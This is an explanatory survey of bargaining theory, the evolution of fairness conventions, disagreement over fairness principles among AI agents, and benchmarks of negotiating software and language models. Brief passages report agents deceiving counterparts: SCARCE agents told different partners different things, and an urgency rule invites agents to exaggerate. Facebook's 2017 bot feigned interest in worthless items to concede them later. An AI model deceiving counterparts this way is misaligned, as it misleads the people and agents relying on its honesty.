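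Members may also try to commit to a demand before the talks begin, as A and B did earlier. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models this in groups of three or more. Each member can announce the smallest share it will accept, and each announcement has a fixed probability of binding that member for the round. When agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. An efficient equilibrium exists only if the group is small enough and commitments are reliable enough.

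A simplified calculation shows that proposals can fail much more often in larger groups. Suppose each member other than the proposer makes a demand that has a one-in-four chance of binding that member, and the group can meet only one binding demand. With three members, the proposal fails one time in 16, as A and B's talks did at the same odds. With ten members, it fails about 70% of the time.

Miettinen and Vanberg find that if the group needs the consent of all but one member, every stationary equilibrium is efficient. A member that commits itself to a large demand is the natural one to exclude, so members compete to be included. For similar reasons, a good alternative to the deal can be a disadvantage under majority rule. In a 2018 experiment by Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg, proposers offered more to members with good alternatives when they needed everyone's vote, but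 more often chose partners with poor alternatives when they needed only a majority.

Majority rule can be wasteful too, because the members who agree may ignore what the others lose. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* discusses cases in which a group should wait because the surplus is likely to grow. Suppose the machine has 12 hours available now but will have 15 if the three agents wait a round, and they lose nothing by waiting. Each agent expects an average of five hours if they wait. Under majority rule, A can get B's vote by giving B five hours now and keep seven, so they settle early and C gets nothing. Under unanimity, A would have to give five hours each to B and C and keep only two, so it prefers to wait.

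When every AI agent in a group must consent to a deal, holdout is a greater danger than exclusion, because no agent can be left out against its will but each can delay the others. Miller and Vanberg's subjects were people, and AI agents might be less inclined to reject an offer out of resentment. However, Buchanan and Tullock's argument doesn't depend on resentment, since an agent that wants a larger share has a reason to hold out whenever the others can't proceed without it. Software could also make it easy to bring hundreds of agents into one negotiation, and the commitment model predicts the worst delays in large groups.

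Requiring the consent of all but one member would help only if the group could do without whichever member refused. If C controls the only network connection to the machine, A and B can outvote C but still need its cooperation to log in.

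## How do shared conventions for dividing things arise?

Several of the games so far have more than one equilibrium, and the agents can't work out which to expect by reasoning alone. People in this position often rely on a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because they expect others to follow it. Splitting equally is one convention, and serving whoever came first is another. Economists and philosophers have modelled how conventions could arise without anyone designing them.

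### Too many stable divisions

Most of these models use the Nash demand game, in which A and B make secret demands and get nothing if these add up to more than 12 hours. The philosopher Brian Skyrms notes in *Evolution of the Social Contract* that any two positive demands that add up to exactly the whole are an equilibrium. For A and B, the equilibria include every division of the 12 hours in which both get some time and B gets no more than the eight hours it can use.

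Rationality doesn't even guarantee that the requests will be compatible. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, note that any pair of demands is possible between two rational agents who each know that the other is rational. A might ask for nine hours because it expects B to ask for three, while B asks for eight because it expects A to ask for four. Both get nothing, even though each made the best reply to the demand it expected. People seem to have little trouble making compatible demands when their positions are alike. Skyrms cites an experiment in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen asked people to divide a dollar, and all of them split it equally.

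Nash chose among the equilibria by introducing a little uncertainty about how much there is to divide, which leads to about six hours each. But this doesn't explain how agents would come to expect that division from each other.

### Learning from past demands

In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young showed that agents could reach Nash's division without knowing anything about each other's utilities. His model has two large groups, one of agents in A's position and one of agents in B's. In each period, one agent from each group plays the demand game. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands, assumes its opponent will behave like the sample, and makes the demand that would do best on average. Occasionally an agent makes a random demand instead, as a mistake or an experiment. Later agents can then sample these new demands.

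If every recent A has asked for nine hours and every recent B for three, the next A does best to ask for nine and the next B for three. The convention therefore lasts until enough errors happen to accumulate.

Suppose agents ask for whole hours and each samples 90 past demands. Some Bs ask for four hours by mistake. An A that sees these errors can keep asking for nine hours and sometimes get nothing, or safely ask for eight. It switches once the errors make up a ninth of its sample, or ten demands. A B would give up one of its three hours only if a third of its sample, or 30 demands, came from As asking for ten. The As are therefore likely to concede first. Once they do, later Bs see these concessions in their samples and ask for four hours deliberately.

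With a convention of six hours each, either side would give way after 15 errors in a sample, whereas at seven and five the As would give way after 13. The equal division is the hardest to upset, so as errors become rarer, the population uses it nearly all the time. Young proved that when agents can divide the good finely, the convention that survives in the long run is close to Nash's solution.

The side that samples more demands gets a larger share, because a few odd demands are less likely to mislead it. If the As sample 180 demands and the Bs still sample 90, the most durable convention gives the As eight hours and the Bs four, since it would then take 23 errors to make either side give way. This is the split given by the weighted version of Nash's rule, with a weight of two thirds for A.

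Young's agents assume the other side will act as it has in the past. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) points out that an agent might gain by predicting the other side's reply and responding to that instead.

### Greedy and modest types

Skyrms studied a single population in which everyone plays the same role and nobody calculates. Each agent always makes the same demand, and demands that earn more become more common through imitation or reproduction. In the replicator dynamics, the standard model of this process, the share xᵢ of the population making demand i changes at the rate

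dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Uᵢ − U),

where Uᵢ is the average payoff from that demand and U is the average for the whole population.

Suppose every agent can use all 12 hours. Modest agents ask for four, fair ones for six and greedy ones for eight. A population of fair agents is stable, but so is one that is half modest and half greedy. In the mixed population, modest agents always get four hours and greedy ones get eight half the time, so both average four. A fair newcomer would average only three, because half of its opponents are greedy, so fair agents can't spread. The mixed population gets a third less than it would by sharing equally, because two greedy agents get nothing when they meet and two modest ones leave four hours unused.

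Alexander and Skyrms measured how often populations get stuck like this. They simulated agents dividing ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random mixtures of demands.

| Final demands, in dimes | Number of runs | Average payoff, in dimes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| Some ask for 4, others for 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| Some ask for 3, others for 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| Some ask for 2, others for 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
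| Some ask for 1, others for 9 | 38 | 1 |

With larger or smaller coins, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division.

Random experiments would eventually free a population from these traps, as in Young's model, but this could take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 stuck at four and six dimes, about 3,333 agents ask for six. Asking for five becomes worthwhile only when fewer than a fifth of the population asks for six, so 1,334 of those agents would have to try asking for five at the same time.

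The result changes if agents tend to meet their own type. Suppose a fifth of each agent's encounters are with its own type and the rest are random. Modest and greedy agents now balance when five eighths of the population is modest, and both still average four hours. But a fair newcomer averages 4.2 hours, so fair agents spread. Skyrms's *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* shows that this amount of correlation leads every mixture of the three types to equal division.

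Interacting with neighbours can produce such correlation. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. More than 99.5% of runs ended in equal division, after about 16 generations on average. When each agent got a new random set of neighbours every generation, the figure fell to about 68%.

Fair agents earn more than greedy ones at the borders between groups. A greedy agent on the edge of a fair cluster earns nothing from its three fair neighbours and six dimes from each modest one, of which it has at most five. It earns at most 30 dimes, while the fair agents beside it earn 35. The greedy agent then copies them, so the cluster grows.

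### Conventions that favour one group

A convention can also depend on features irrelevant to the division. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents that could demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a good. Each agent remembered its recent opponents' demands and usually made the best reply to them, but sometimes chose at random.

With 100 indistinguishable agents, some runs settled on equal shares. In others, agents came to demand either 30% or 70%. An agent that has never met a demand for 50% has no reason to try one, because a demand for 70% would succeed against the same opponents. These agents often made incompatible demands or left part of the good unclaimed, and averaged only about a quarter of it each. In one run, this pattern lasted for more than a billion periods.

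Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark tag and half a light one. The tags had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents could see them and remember how each group had behaved. In some runs, the two groups shared equally. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70% whenever they met light ones.

Chance encounters are enough to start this. If more than 40% of the dark agents that a light agent remembers asked for 70%, and the rest asked for 50%, the light agent's best choice is to ask for 30%. Once more than about 71% of the light agents that a dark agent remembers have asked for 30%, the dark agent's best choice is to ask for 70%. Each agent is then responding sensibly to its experience, and one that resisted alone would usually get nothing.

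In theory, equal sharing still prevails in the very long run. But even with only ten agents in each group, the shift from this kind of inequality to equal sharing was too rare for Axtell and colleagues to study systematically.

### How much depends on the modelling?

In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) reproduced Skyrms's results and questioned why every type should tend to meet its own kind. Bargainers who know each other can often choose their partners. Fair agents gain by meeting each other, greedy agents gain by avoiding each other, and modest agents get the same whomever they meet.

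When only the fair agents sought out others like themselves, the trap of greedy and modest types returned. When greedy agents also avoided each other, the range of starting points leading to the trap grew by about 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when choosing partners reduced agents' payoffs.

Skyrms replied that he had claimed only the beginning of an explanation, and that his model with correlation keeps its main features under small changes to the equations. But letting greedy agents avoid each other is a larger change. The neighbourhood model is a better answer, because correlation arises there without anyone seeking it. Alexander developed this reply in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*. The reply is more convincing for people who deal mainly with those who live nearby than for programs that can contact thousands of partners and look for modest ones.

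Which division becomes the convention also depends on how agents make mistakes. In a contract game, the two sides get nothing unless they name the same division. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several models of how agents learn in these games. If mistakes are random, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division survives in the long run. If agents depart from the convention only in ways that could benefit them, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) show that Nash's division survives. If, in addition, agents make costly mistakes less often, the egalitarian division survives. For the machine, these divisions give A 7.2, 6 and 9 hours respectively, so together the models support equal hours much less firmly than any one of them suggests.

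A more recent model lets preferences evolve as well. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* compares selfish agents with agents who dislike inequality, and who subtract a fraction of the difference between the two shares from the value of their own. If that fraction is a quarter, a share of 2.5 units is worth only 1.25 to them when the other side gets 7.5. Agents play repeatedly with the same partner and learn as they go, and the types that collect more goods become more common. Torsell finds that agents who dislike inequality take over the population, but that this depends on letting them learn during their lifetimes.

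### Populations of language models

Language models learn from human writing, so a population of them may already lean towards equal splits. Much of the evidence on their conventions comes from naming games, in which two agents succeed if they pick the same name. The review *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that populations of language models develop shared conventions and can develop a strong collective bias towards one name even when no individual agent favours it.

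*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every language model that reached a convention did so at least twice as fast as the classical model of the naming game. In one run with 24 agents, six that always used a different name converted all the others within 162 interactions. But agents in a naming game lose nothing by adopting another agent's name, whereas a convention for dividing machine time can leave one side with less.

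*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) had pairs of different models divide a dollar for five rounds. In a sample exchange, Phi-3-medium asked for 40 cents and its partner asked for 50, which left ten cents unclaimed. In the next round, they asked for 45 and 75 cents, more than a dollar in total, so both got nothing. These are the two kinds of waste in Skyrms's trap, though one exchange isn't enough to tell how often they occur.

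*SCARCE* (2026) comes closer to A and B's problem. Its coding agents compete for scarce places in a queue and negotiate over who goes first. Some groups settled on the rule that the agent with the earliest deadline goes first, and one agent with five seconds left called the front place "a hard necessity, not a preference". In another case, three agents exchanged proposals until all voted for the same schedule. Some agents also told different partners different things to get the outcome they wanted. So language models can use discussion to create rules for dividing a resource, which the agents in the older simulations could not do. However, prioritizing urgent work gives agents a reason to exaggerate their urgency.

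Agents that behave alike are not necessarily following a convention. Two programs may both ask for six hours because their training favours equal splits, regardless of what each expects the other to ask for. Agents following a convention would change their demands once they learned that others had changed theirs. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises current work on societies of language models for not measuring the agents' expectations.

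AI agents might also shift the conventions of people they deal with. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people and AI agents play the ultimatum game. In the model, a smaller number of AI agents can sustain fair offers if they adapt their behaviour to enforce fairness than if they are fair unconditionally.

The runs by Axtell and colleagues show that separate populations can settle on different conventions even if their members follow identical rules. AI agents may not even start out alike, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models. Agents on one network might come to share machine time equally, while those on another give eight of the 12 hours to whichever has the earlier deadline.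 Either convention avoids waste among agents that share it, but if an agent from the first network asks for six hours and one from the second asks for eight, their requests exceed the 12 hours available and both get nothing.

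## What happens when agents hold different ideas of a fair deal?

Suppose A insists on the egalitarian rule, which gives A nine hours on the machine, and B insists on the utilitarian rule, which gives B eight. Together they demand 17 hours, but only 12 are available, so both get nothing. Both would have been better off agreeing to either rule. Both rules are also impartial, because if A and B exchanged roles, each rule would exchange their shares.

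This is normative disagreement, in which agents apply different principles to choose among mutually beneficial deals. A and B could know each other's utilities and principles perfectly and still fail to agree. Each has adopted the principle that favours it, though not necessarily out of greed, and an opponent can't easily tell whether a principle is sincere or just convenient.

### Games with more than one way to cooperate

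In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study what happens when AI systems interact after being trained separately. They classify games by whether the players could disagree about what cooperation means. Their examples are versions of a game in which two people choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert and gain only if they choose the same one.

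| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the symmetric bargaining problem, the players prefer different concerts, but they can decide by tossing a coin that both can see. This gives each player an average payoff of 2.5, and it is the best choice under every impartial welfare function.

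The asymmetric game has no such obvious answer. Bach gives the larger sum (5 instead of 4), while Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less (2 instead of 1). A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5), which have a larger product (4.5) than the payoffs from either concert (4). Agents that maximise the sum, the smaller payoff and the product can therefore each defend a different choice.

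Impartiality still excludes some outcomes. If the two concerts gave (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player could not defend the second concert on any impartial ground, because it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with much less. But A's and B's rules are both impartial, so this requirement excludes neither.

### Agents that learned separately

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent considers how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns, without being given a welfare function. The other algorithm, a version of tit-for-tat, learns how two agents would act to maximise a chosen welfare function, cooperates on those terms, and punishes a partner that departs from them. The original version maximised the sum of the payoffs, but Stastny and colleagues generalised it to any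 welfare function and compared the sum with a function that also penalises inequality.

Agents played both with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners from separate training runs (cross-play). Both algorithms usually cooperated in cross-play in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In repeated asymmetric bargaining problems, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when both had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

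One of these games was an asymmetric version of the coin game. Two agents move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The agents must reach one of the coins together to pick it up, and it benefits one of them more. The other coin belongs to a single agent. Always taking the joint coin maximises the sum of their payoffs, but a welfare function that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take its own coin.

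The tit-for-tat agents in this game were scored from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best outcome under at least one of the two welfare functions. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximised the sum of their payoffs and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. Pairs with one agent of each kind scored 0.12. Some agents mistook their partner's different principle for cheating and punished it.

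However, the score was 0.92 when the two agents swapped principles, probably because each then followed the principle that favoured the other. Similarly, if A followed the utilitarian rule and B the egalitarian one, A would want only four hours and B three. Some time would go unused, but they wouldn't clash. In the concert game, even generous agents can fail to coordinate, because each may go to the other's favourite concert.

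LOLA produced little extra failure in the asymmetric coin game because most of its agents had learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. In the concert game, agents from different LOLA training runs often failed to meet because they had learned to choose different concerts.

These were small learned policies in simple games, and each agent knew the other's rewards. Language models can at least discuss their principles. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents based on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 hold three-round debates about how to allocate a hospital's resources among eight patients. In a sample case, five patients needed intensive care but the hospital had only three beds. One agent could look up texts on an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other either had no assigned framework or had instructions to favour certain demographic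 groups over patients with greater clinical need.

Chaki and colleagues found that the final joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. The agents with an ethical framework moderated their biased partners without fully converting them. But the agents weren't dividing anything between themselves and lost nothing by disagreeing, so the experiment doesn't test how often such differences would end in impasse. The agents also didn't consistently follow the frameworks they had been given, which would make it harder to predict an opponent's behavior from its stated principles.

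### Agents that accept more than one principle

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different principles in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one, and if its partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions.

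In the concert game, two agents that each accept both principles have an even chance of matching on each pick, so they usually coordinate within a few rounds. If one agent accepts both and the other accepts only one, they settle on the principle they share. Agents fail to coordinate only if they share no acceptable principle. In the asymmetric coin game, making one member of the worst pair flexible raised the pair's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member it was.

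A rigid agent can take advantage of a flexible one. In the asymmetric concert game, the average payoffs are roughly as follows, ignoring the rounds lost at the start.

| | Player 2 accepts both principles | Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both principles | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by being rigid if the other is flexible, so choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem. In the equilibrium where both players are sometimes rigid, each is rigid a third of the time, and bargaining fails completely for one pair in nine.

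DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for two AIs that can each bind themselves to demand 60% of a resource. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But each may fear that the other would then demand more, and so prefer to commit to a demand it can't drop.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do against partners with different principles. If player 1's Bach policy earned more than 2 on average against player 2's Stravinsky policy, player 1 would gain by switching to it from the arrangement in which both choose Stravinsky, so that arrangement would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can get at most 1. The two can therefore get no more than (2, 1), which is worse than agreeing on either concert. For A and B, the corresponding limit is (4, 9),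 with four hours going to A, three to B and five unused. An agent can do better only by adopting a policy that others could exploit.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Agent A needs a way to make deals with agent B, which may honestly disagree about what is fair, without giving other agents a reason to fake a disagreement. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed that A accept a deal it considers unfair only if B also does worse than it would have done under the deal A considers fair.

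An agent can discourage offers it considers unfair by accepting them only some of the time. Tom Shlomi, who attributes the method to Yudkowsky's post, describes accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better on average by making a fair one. If a fair deal would give each side $10, and the other trader proposes to take $15 and leave you $4, you accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, so the other trader gets just under $10 on average.

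Suppose A thinks nine hours are fair, which would leave B with three hours and a utility of 9. B offers A six hours and keeps six, which are worth 18 to B. A should accept slightly less than half (9/18) of the time.

| A's response to an offer of six hours | A's average gain | B's average gain | B's result compared with offering nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 6 | 18 | 9 more |
| Accept 49% of the time | 2.94 | 8.82 | 0.18 less |
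| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 9 less |

If A always accepts, B has no reason to offer nine hours and may offer even fewer than six. If A always refuses, A also deters exploitation, but both get nothing whenever B sincerely thinks six hours are fair and won't offer more. Accepting 49% of the time saves almost half of the value in those cases, but A still loses 3.06 and B loses 9.18 on average compared with always accepting. A lower offer doesn't help B, because A is less likely to accept it. If B offers four hours, A accepts just under 37.5% of the time, which leaves B's average below 9 and A's below 1.5.

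The method works only if B believes A will follow it. As in the ultimatum game, A's refusal is an empty threat unless A has committed itself or has a reputation to protect. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that such a commitment might develop during training because agents with it do better, that it might come from imitating people, or that the AI system or its overseers might create it deliberately.

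Refusals must also leave B worse off. If B can repeat its offer immediately, it will need only about two attempts on average and will end up with the full 18. A would have to make its refusals final or accept less often. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about buyers who can go to other sellers. If a seller tries to punish a buyer for offering an unfairly low price by selling it only half as many goods, the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

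Yudkowsky's own version is deterministic. Each agent lists deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is less fair to that agent and slightly worse for the other side. A list might begin with gains of (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is the listing agent's own gain. The two agents then look for a deal that appears on both lists.

For A and B, this can waste much less than random refusals. A could accept six hours if B takes just under three and the rest are left idle. B would still gain just under 9, but A would gain 6 instead of about 3. If B thinks six hours each is fair, the same principle would let B accept this deal with one change, that A takes slightly less than six hours, because both would then get less than B considers fair.

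In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the small penalties, so that each side gets exactly what the other thinks it deserves. This gives (6, 9) in the example above. In the original clash between the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, it gives (4, 9), the most that unexploitable agents could get. Another commenter objected that an agent's opinion about fairness would then affect only the other side's payoff. The agent could lower the other side's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything. Yudkowsky's penalties give it a reason to be moderate. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to more than two players by giving each one a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

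### Bargaining over the rule

The (4, 9) outcome leaves five hours idle, so A and B might prefer to settle which rule to use, for example by tossing a coin between the two. A would get either nine hours or four, an average of 6.5, and B's utility would average 16.5. Both averages are far better than nothing, and all the hours would be used. But A could ask to add the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the draw, which would raise its average to about 6.7 hours. They would then have to agree on which rules to include and how likely each should be.

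Meta-bargaining is economists' term for bargaining between agents with different ideas of a fair deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution is Optimal* (van Damme, 1986) studies a procedure in which each side names a bargaining solution and claims the payoff that solution gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the sides discard every deal that gives either of them more than it just claimed, then apply their solutions again to the remaining deals.

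Suppose A chooses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 7.2 hours, and B chooses Nash's, which gives each of them six. They discard deals that give A more than 7.2 hours or B more than six, then recalculate their claims and repeat the process. Nash's rule ignores unused options, so B's claim doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the best each side could get, so A's claim falls to about 6.5 hours, then 6.3, and approaches the six hours that Nash's rule would have given it at the start. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) notes that this convergence on Nash's solution depends on conditions related to risk aversion.

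The procedure doesn't resolve the original clash, because the egalitarian and utilitarian rules both ignore unused options. A would keep claiming nine hours and B eight, however often they repeated the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's procedure can also fail to reach the Pareto frontier, and modifies the procedure while keeping its conclusions. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designs a game that lets the players choose any bargaining solution and still supports Nash's.

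Even then, A and B would have to agree to play a game that leads to Nash's solution. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a procedure in which bargainers can revise their claims or make a final offer. It leads to Nash's solution if it allows no revisions and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if it allows all revisions. So A would want to allow revisions, and B would want to forbid them.

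Any method of choosing a fairness rule favours someone, so agents have to bargain over the method too. Torges describes this regress as "incompatibility problems all the way down". Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni notes that the regress can affect these too, because the agents may insist on different improvements.

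Agents could dispute any method, but the regress ends as soon as they reach a question on which they agree. A and B might both accept a coin toss that neither considers ideal, because they would lose more from further delay than they could gain by arguing. Such an agreement is harder to reach if their training or an earlier commitment has already fixed the rule that each will accept.

### The same principle with different beliefs

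Agents that agree about fairness can still make incompatible demands. Suppose A and B both accept Nash's rule, and some outside event might end their talks. A is sure that it would then get time on another machine, worth 4 to it, while B is sure that A would get nothing. Nash's rule gives A eight hours by A's calculation and gives each agent six by B's, so together they demand 14 hours when only 12 are available.

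Agents that disagree because they have seen different evidence may be able to resolve the disagreement by sharing it. Sharing evidence works less well if they had different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. Torges points out that an AI system's priors could depend on accidents of its training, such as the random numbers it started from or the opponents it practised against. Two systems might also explain the same behaviour differently. If one makes a serious threat and the other thinks it is a bluff, the conflict may escalate even if both have the same idea of a fair deal.

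### Would a shared culture prevent these clashes?

One reason for optimism is that some deals are focal points, meaning they stand out enough for each agent to expect the other to choose them. AI systems that learned from much the same human writing may find the same deals natural. Torges also considers the possibility that advanced systems would reason together about which principles are acceptable. Yudkowsky argues that his proposal would also encourage agreement, because an agent with an unusually self-serving idea of fairness would get less from everyone who used it.

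The principles may not differ much. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, defines a distance between bargaining solutions and finds that those of Nash, Raiffa, and Kalai and Smorodinsky are strongly consistent with one another, though the utilitarian rule has some problematic cases. This fits the machine example, where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ by only 1.2 hours, and the egalitarian and utilitarian rules differ by five hours.

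But similar training doesn't guarantee compatible behaviour. The LOLA agents used the same algorithm in the same game and still settled on different concerns. People who grow up in different cultures bargain differently too. Torges cites a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies, while those of Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%. Most studies find that people cooperate less when bargaining between cultures than within them, although Torges considers this weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers.

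Developers who want their negotiators to win may also train a shared sense of fairness out of them. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research that traces language models' fairness in bargaining to their initial training on text, and other research that links unfair behaviour to prompts that push them to maximise reward. In an older negotiation task called Deal or No Deal, further training for reward removed the balance between the two sides.

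Even a small difference can cause an impasse if neither side will adjust. If A demands the 7.2 hours it would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B demands the six it would get under Nash's, their demands exceed the 12 available hours by 1.2 and both get nothing. If each instead accepted what the other considered fair for it, A would get six hours, B would get 4.8, and only 1.2 would go unused.

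## How well do artificial negotiators bargain?

Zeuthen's procedure specifies which side should concede next, but an agent can follow it only if it knows the other side's utilities. Most early negotiating software used rules that don't require that knowledge.

### Concession formulas and competitions

In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described several families of such rules. An agent can concede as time runs out, as some other resource runs out, or by imitating the other side's concessions. In a simple version of the time-based rule, an agent starts with a demand of D and is willing to give up C by the deadline. When a fraction s of the time has passed, it asks for

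D − C × sᵏ.

The agent concedes steadily if k is 1, concedes very little until the end if k is large, and makes most of its concessions early if k is below 1.

Suppose A starts by asking for all 12 hours and B for eight, and each will give up eight hours by the deadline. If both concede steadily, they agree halfway through, with eight hours for A and four for B. If A switches to k = 5, they agree about three quarters of the way through, and A gets about ten hours. Each agent gains by conceding more slowly than the other, but if B switches too, they return to the eight-four split and reach it only after 87% of the time has gone.

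From 2010, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gave researchers a common test. In the early contests, two programs alternated offers on several issues for three minutes. Each was given its own utilities but not its opponent's, so the entrants relied on opponent modelling, or estimating the other side's preferences from its offers. If an opponent keeps changing how much storage it asks for but never gives up any processor time, it probably values processor time more.

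HardHeaded, the winner in 2011, used a model of its opponent's preferences. It conceded very slowly, and when several offers were about equally good for itself, it chose the one its model rated best for the opponent. An agent can find trades between issues this way without asking the other side about its priorities. Agent K, the winner in 2010, used its opponent's past offers to estimate how good a deal it could eventually expect, and adjusted its demands to match.

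Later programs learned their strategies from data. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Etan Green and E. Barry Plunkett, who trained neural networks on past eBay negotiations. Green and Plunkett's agents outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

### Learning to talk

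None of these programs used ordinary language. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls that they valued differently. They trained a neural network to imitate these conversations, but it gave in too easily, so they had it practise against a copy of itself with a reward for good deals. It then bargained harder. Without being programmed to, it also sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could concede it later.

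Meta's program Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, without binding promises, and then all move at once. Its planning module used the conversations to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and its language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The score depends on both how Cicero negotiated and how it moved its pieces, so it doesn't isolate bargaining skill.

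General-purpose language models now negotiate without a separate planning module or training on negotiations. Researchers have tested them mostly on buying and selling, where one can calculate how much each side could have gained.

### Missed deals

Language models rarely walk away from a good deal in these tests. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time.

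About 35% of the used-car negotiations that Larsen studied ended without a sale, but this comparison makes the models look better than they are, because some of the dealers were right not to trade. Liang and Xu's prompts also gave the agents the payoff formulas, the probabilities of different levels of demand and the cost of delay, all of which a dealer has to judge from experience.

The instructions people give their agents affect how often they agree. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and each met all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth.

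Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. They earned less per deal, but in the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

A negotiator can be firm on price and still reach agreement. Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models play both buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations over a single item, with each side's limit private. The most successful model opened far above cost and then conceded gradually. It had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. A seller that lowers its price in stages can charge a keen buyer more and still sell to a less keen one. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures,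 perhaps because a buyer that raises its offer quickly reaches its limit early and has nothing left to concede.

Deals also fail when agents know a lot about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much ten recent models knew. In one test, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The highest bid was matched with the lowest ask, the next highest bid with the next lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

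When the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 94.6% of the possible gains, and copies of Grok 4.7 obtained 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%.

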